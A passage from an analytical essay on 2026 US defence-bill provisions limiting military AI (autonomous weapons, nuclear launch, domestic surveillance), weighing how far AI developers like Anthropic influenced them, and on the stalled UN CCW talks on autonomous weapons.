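The committee also dropped Gillibrand's ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets and kept only the ban on letting AI decide to launch. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would forbid using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The Arms Control Association found this ban less specific than the protections in other Democratic senators' bills. A less specific ban gives Pentagon lawyers more room to argue that a particular search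 of purchased data does not count as profiling.

The draft was also open to autonomous weapons. It urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies, and the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary highlights permission to set up a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. The office that would test whether weapons work as expected faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. A legal duty to test would be much less effective if the cut left few people to do the testing.

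### The House version and the compromise

The House Armed Services Committee approved its own bill on 4 June. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* explains that members were worried about AI that generates target lists and operational plans. The bill would direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to these activities, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called a "big change".

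In one way the House went further than the Senate committee. Armed forces already use general-purpose models for planning and for recommending targets, so extending the directive to such work would affect many more decisions than a rule about fully autonomous weapons. But the House left the Pentagon to write the new rule, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, might well write a weak one. Restraint was also not the bill's main message. The House Armed Services Committee's list of sections places the policy update right after a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. The committee's one-page summary, *FY27 NDAA*, promotes faster work on autonomous systems and mentions no limits on AI.

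The House passed its bill on 22 July. On 8 December, the two parties' leaders on the Senate committee released a compromise text, which the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) describes as a product of the House bill and the committee's draft. The full Senate therefore seems never to have voted on the guardrails, which probably made them easier to drop because most senators had not had to take a public position on them.

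The compromise is the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Four headings in its first two titles, which deal with buying and developing equipment, concern AI or autonomy:

- section 113 sets standards for "networked, autonomous, kinetic capabilities" against small drones;
- section 226 contains "operational autonomy requirements" for uncrewed ships;
- section 234 creates a pilot programme for tools that protect the data of AI systems;
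- section 241 asks for a plan and report on "drone-centric" reconnaissance and security formations.

Judging by their headings, these four provisions help the armed forces use autonomy or make it more secure, and none of them limits lethal force or surveillance. The headings show that the promotion of autonomy survived, but the negotiators may have kept the guardrails elsewhere in the compromise. The House had put its policy update much later in its bill, in section 1513, and the compromise has nine divisions, one of which covers the intelligence agencies.

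The rest of the compromise gives some reason for pessimism. The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) reports that it authorises $1.141 trillion and sets no limits on the war with Iran. Democrats could not get a restriction on the war, so they may have had little bargaining power left to restrict the software used in it. But Republicans give up far less by accepting a rule that mostly repeats Pentagon policy than by limiting a president's war, so the rule could still survive. The compromise had not become law as of 9 December.

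### What one would expect to find if developers mattered

If developers influenced this legislation, the bills should have come soon after the developers acted. Sponsors should cite the developers, legislators should have heard their testimony, and some of the bills' wording should come from their statements or their companies' rules.

The timing is consistent with developer pressure having influenced the Senate draft, which came less than four months after Anthropic's refusal. Bloomberg Law describes the draft as the committee's first attempt at this kind of regulation. But legislators were already watching how the Pentagon applied its directive. The Institute for Law & AI lists a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons among the notable AI provisions of the previous year's NDAA, which became law in December 2025.

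Neither Gillibrand's bill nor Schiff's refers to Anthropic or to engineers' warnings. Bills often open with findings that explain why Congress should act, but both of these go straight from the title to the definitions. Bloomberg Law's headline attributes the Senate provisions to "Anthropic fears". That is evidence of how a well-informed news outlet understood them, but it is much weaker evidence of the sponsors' motives than a statement from a sponsor would be.

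There is even less evidence about testimony. The Senate committee writes most of its defence bill behind closed doors, so developers could have briefed its staff without leaving a public record. The groups that lobbied openly were mostly professional advocates. In June Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, asked the leaders of both armed services committees in a letter to guarantee that members of the armed forces make the final decision over lethal autonomous weapons. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, made a similar case. Advocacy groups had also sponsored SB 53 in California. Developers may draw attention to a problem, but other people usually do the work of getting a bill passed.

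AI companies appear to have borrowed most of the language they share with the government from the Pentagon. The Pentagon has used the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" since 2012, three years before researchers published their open letter against autonomous weapons and six years before Google wrote its AI Principles. Google's contract of April 2026 reportedly calls for "appropriate" human oversight, and OpenAI's refers to Pentagon policy.

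### The school in Minab and other causes

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials reported more than 150 deaths, most of them children. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary US military inquiry blamed an American strike that relied on outdated information about the site. Democrats in Congress asked whether AI had helped select the target. Nobody has publicly shown that it did, and old data can also mislead human analysts, but legislators began to worry about how the Pentagon chooses its targets.

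Anthropic's deadline had expired the evening before, so the dates cannot separate the two causes. The content of the provisions is more helpful.

| Provision | Where the idea had appeared before | Could Anthropic's refusal explain it? | Could Minab explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgment over lethal force | Directive 3000.09 | Partly | Partly |
| No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons | A bipartisan proposal in 2023 | Hardly | Hardly |
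| Limits on surveillance in the United States | Earlier bills on data that agencies buy | Yes | No |
| House rule on planning and target selection | Long-running debate about AI that recommends targets | Hardly | Yes |

The surveillance limits are the best evidence for Anthropic's influence. A missile strike in Iran gives lawmakers no reason to restrict the analysis of Americans' personal data, and they would be unlikely to pair such a rule with one on autonomous weapons unless someone had already linked the two, as Anthropic had. The House provision on target lists suggests that Anthropic had less influence, because its red lines do not explain why the House wanted those rules. Anthropic had not objected to Claude recommending targets to human officers.

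The bills' content is more informative than their timing, as an example with made-up numbers illustrates. Suppose someone initially thinks it 50% likely that the Senate committee would not have acted without Anthropic's refusal. If that is true, bills in the spring of 2026 were 90% likely. If it is false, they were still 60% likely because of the war. The bills' appearance that spring then raises the estimate only to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.30) = 60%. Suppose also that the bills were 80% likely to include a limit on domestic surveillance if the refusal was necessary, and 30% likely otherwise. Finding such a limit raises the estimate from 60% to 0.48 ÷ (0.48 + 0.12) = 80%. A reader who thinks Congress would have taken up purchased data anyway, given that the House passed a bill on it in 2024, would use a figure higher than 30% and end up less convinced.

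Public opinion explains little about the timing. An Ipsos poll in 26 countries found 61% of people opposed to lethal autonomous weapons as early as December 2018, but Congress did not ban them. Opinion may have made the proposals safe to support, but something else must have prompted legislators to act in 2026.

Party politics explains more. Democrats wrote almost all the separate bills, in an election year, about a Republican administration fighting an unpopular war. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reports that the House committee approved its bill after "politically charged debates" about Iran and other subjects. Democrats had a motive to attack Hegseth even if no engineer had complained. The agreement of Republicans on the Senate committee is more surprising. They most likely agreed because the draft repeated requirements already in the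 Pentagon's directive, and the rest of the bill encouraged autonomous weapons.

The fate of Gillibrand's proposals supports this explanation. Her June bill combined bans on certain uses with a duty for AI companies to report security incidents and worrying behaviour by their models. Her October bill with the Republican Jim Banks kept the reporting deadlines but seems to have dropped the bans, since Vincent describes only reporting requirements and voluntary guidance. It is easier to get Republican support for requiring companies to report to the Pentagon than for restricting the Pentagon's own conduct.

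Developers probably did affect the legislation, mainly by getting domestic surveillance into a defence bill and by making an old argument about autonomous weapons urgent. Most of this effect came from a company's refusal and the government's retaliation. Whether the employees who signed letters at Google and OpenAI added anything is much less clear. Like Alex Turner's petition at Google, the senators' bills cover domestic surveillance but not surveillance of foreigners. The bills might well have left foreigners out without the petition, because American legislators rarely protect foreigners from American intelligence.

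### Researchers at the UN

AI researchers have been involved in diplomacy on autonomous weapons for much longer. In October 2013 more than 270 engineers, computer scientists and roboticists from 37 countries signed a statement calling for a ban. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group made up largely of academics, organised the statement. A month later the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, agreed to discuss autonomous weapons.

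At their first meeting, in May 2014, the diplomats heard from the roboticists Ronald Arkin, who thought machines might one day obey the laws of war better than frightened soldiers do, and Noel Sharkey, who doubted that machines could reliably tell a soldier from a civilian. Stuart Russell, the AI professor, spoke to the diplomats the following year. In August 2017 the founders of 116 robotics and AI companies wrote to the convention's members asking them to find a way to protect civilians from autonomous weapons. That November, Russell and the Future of Life Institute showed delegates *Slaughterbots*, a short film about tiny drones that identify people by their faces and kill them.

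Researchers explained the technology to diplomats and attracted far more press coverage than an expert meeting in Geneva normally gets. Their effect on the content of the talks is less obvious. The best-known phrase in the debate, "meaningful human control", came in 2013 from Article 36, a British arms-control organisation. Ministries also had their own military engineers, and governments that opposed a ban could quote the argument of Arkin, a respected scientist.

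### How governments consulted industry

Companies had a larger role in the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. The summits cover all military AI, including the decision support that the CCW talks leave out, and brought company representatives, academics and military officers together with ministers. But only governments endorse the final documents, none of which is binding.

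| Summit | Governments endorsing the outcome | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

A government gives up very little by endorsing a voluntary text, so the fall in endorsements between the Seoul and A Coruña summits is a bad sign for anything stronger. The A Coruña summit, the third, took place three weeks before Anthropic's deadline. By then, the US government would no longer sign even a non-binding statement similar to ones it had supported earlier.

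The UN has consulted industry too. In December 2024 the General Assembly asked the secretary-general to collect views on military AI, and invited companies and scientists to contribute alongside governments. The UN's disarmament research institute also runs a roundtable on AI, security and ethics, which it launched with Microsoft in 2024. Such meetings can help diplomats avoid rules that engineers could not implement. But companies normally send policy staff, who represent their employer's interests as a supplier. Engineers who object to their company's military contracts are unlikely to attend, so consulting industry is a poor substitute for hearing from developers.

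### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, and the talks ran over into Saturday. Before the meeting, Travers (2026) explained in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* that states were to consider what could form the basis of a future instrument on autonomous weapons. Binding rules had wide support. By midweek, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* had counted 98 governments in favour. The group campaigns for a treaty, but it based its count on public statements, which limits the risk of wishful thinking.

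The conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Russia had blocked the agenda on the Monday, and at the end it refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that states decided instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose content and legal status remain open. It could in theory become a binding protocol, but a later meeting would have to agree to that, again by consensus. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also holds both Russia and the United States responsible.

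Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the result "an empty agreement". That seems slightly too harsh, because the talks continue and the word "instrument" leaves more room than another exchange of views would. But opponents now have another chance to delay at each stage of the drafting.

### Why expert support has not produced a treaty

The consensus rule is the immediate reason. If all 98 supporters are among the CCW's 128 members, they make up about 77%, which would be enough under a two-thirds rule. Under consensus, one government can block the other 127, so researchers gain nothing more by persuading a 99th supporter while any member still objects.

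The rule cannot be the whole explanation, since the same convention once banned a weapon before any army had used it widely. In 1995 its members prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently, and medical experts and the Red Cross helped to make the case. But armies could give up blinding lasers without losing much because they had other ways to disable an enemy soldier, and the United States came to support the ban. Autonomous weapons are far more attractive to armed forces because they can keep working when an enemy jams their radio link, and one operator can send out many of them at once.

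The theory of epistemic communities predicts this result, since Russia and the United States already know what they want from autonomous weapons. American and Soviet scientists succeeded in promoting an agreement on missile defence partly because both governments already had reasons to want one. No comparable shared interest has appeared on military AI, except perhaps in keeping it away from nuclear launch decisions.

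Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, without the objectors. Governments did this for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and many armies gave up the weapons. Neither Russia nor the United States joined either treaty. In 2025 several European countries, including Finland and Poland, began leaving the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons could bind the states willing to sign, stigmatize the weapons and give developers in those states a law to cite when they refuse work. It would not bind the armed forces that spend the most on these weapons, and its members might withdraw in a crisis.

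### How far the two tracks have got

On the four-level scale of effect, the US track had gone further in ten months than the UN track had in 13 years. American developers and their supporters changed or revealed opinion, and Anthropic's refusal was a company decision that it kept to under heavy pressure. OpenAI's surveillance clause changed a contract term, although its enforceability is doubtful. The Senate committee's draft was a serious attempt at a binding rule, but it is not law, and the guardrails reach the fourth level only if they are in the final NDAA and it is enacted.

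At the UN, researchers have helped change opinion among governments as well as their colleagues. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution on autonomous weapons that called for further consultations. Diplomacy does not normally produce company decisions or contract terms, so it has to move directly from the first level, opinion, to the fourth, binding law, and it has not done so. Many of the 98 governments could make some progress without Russia by passing national laws or refusing to buy such weapons. A company that wanted to sell to them would then need a product that met their rules, regardless of what the Pentagon accepted.
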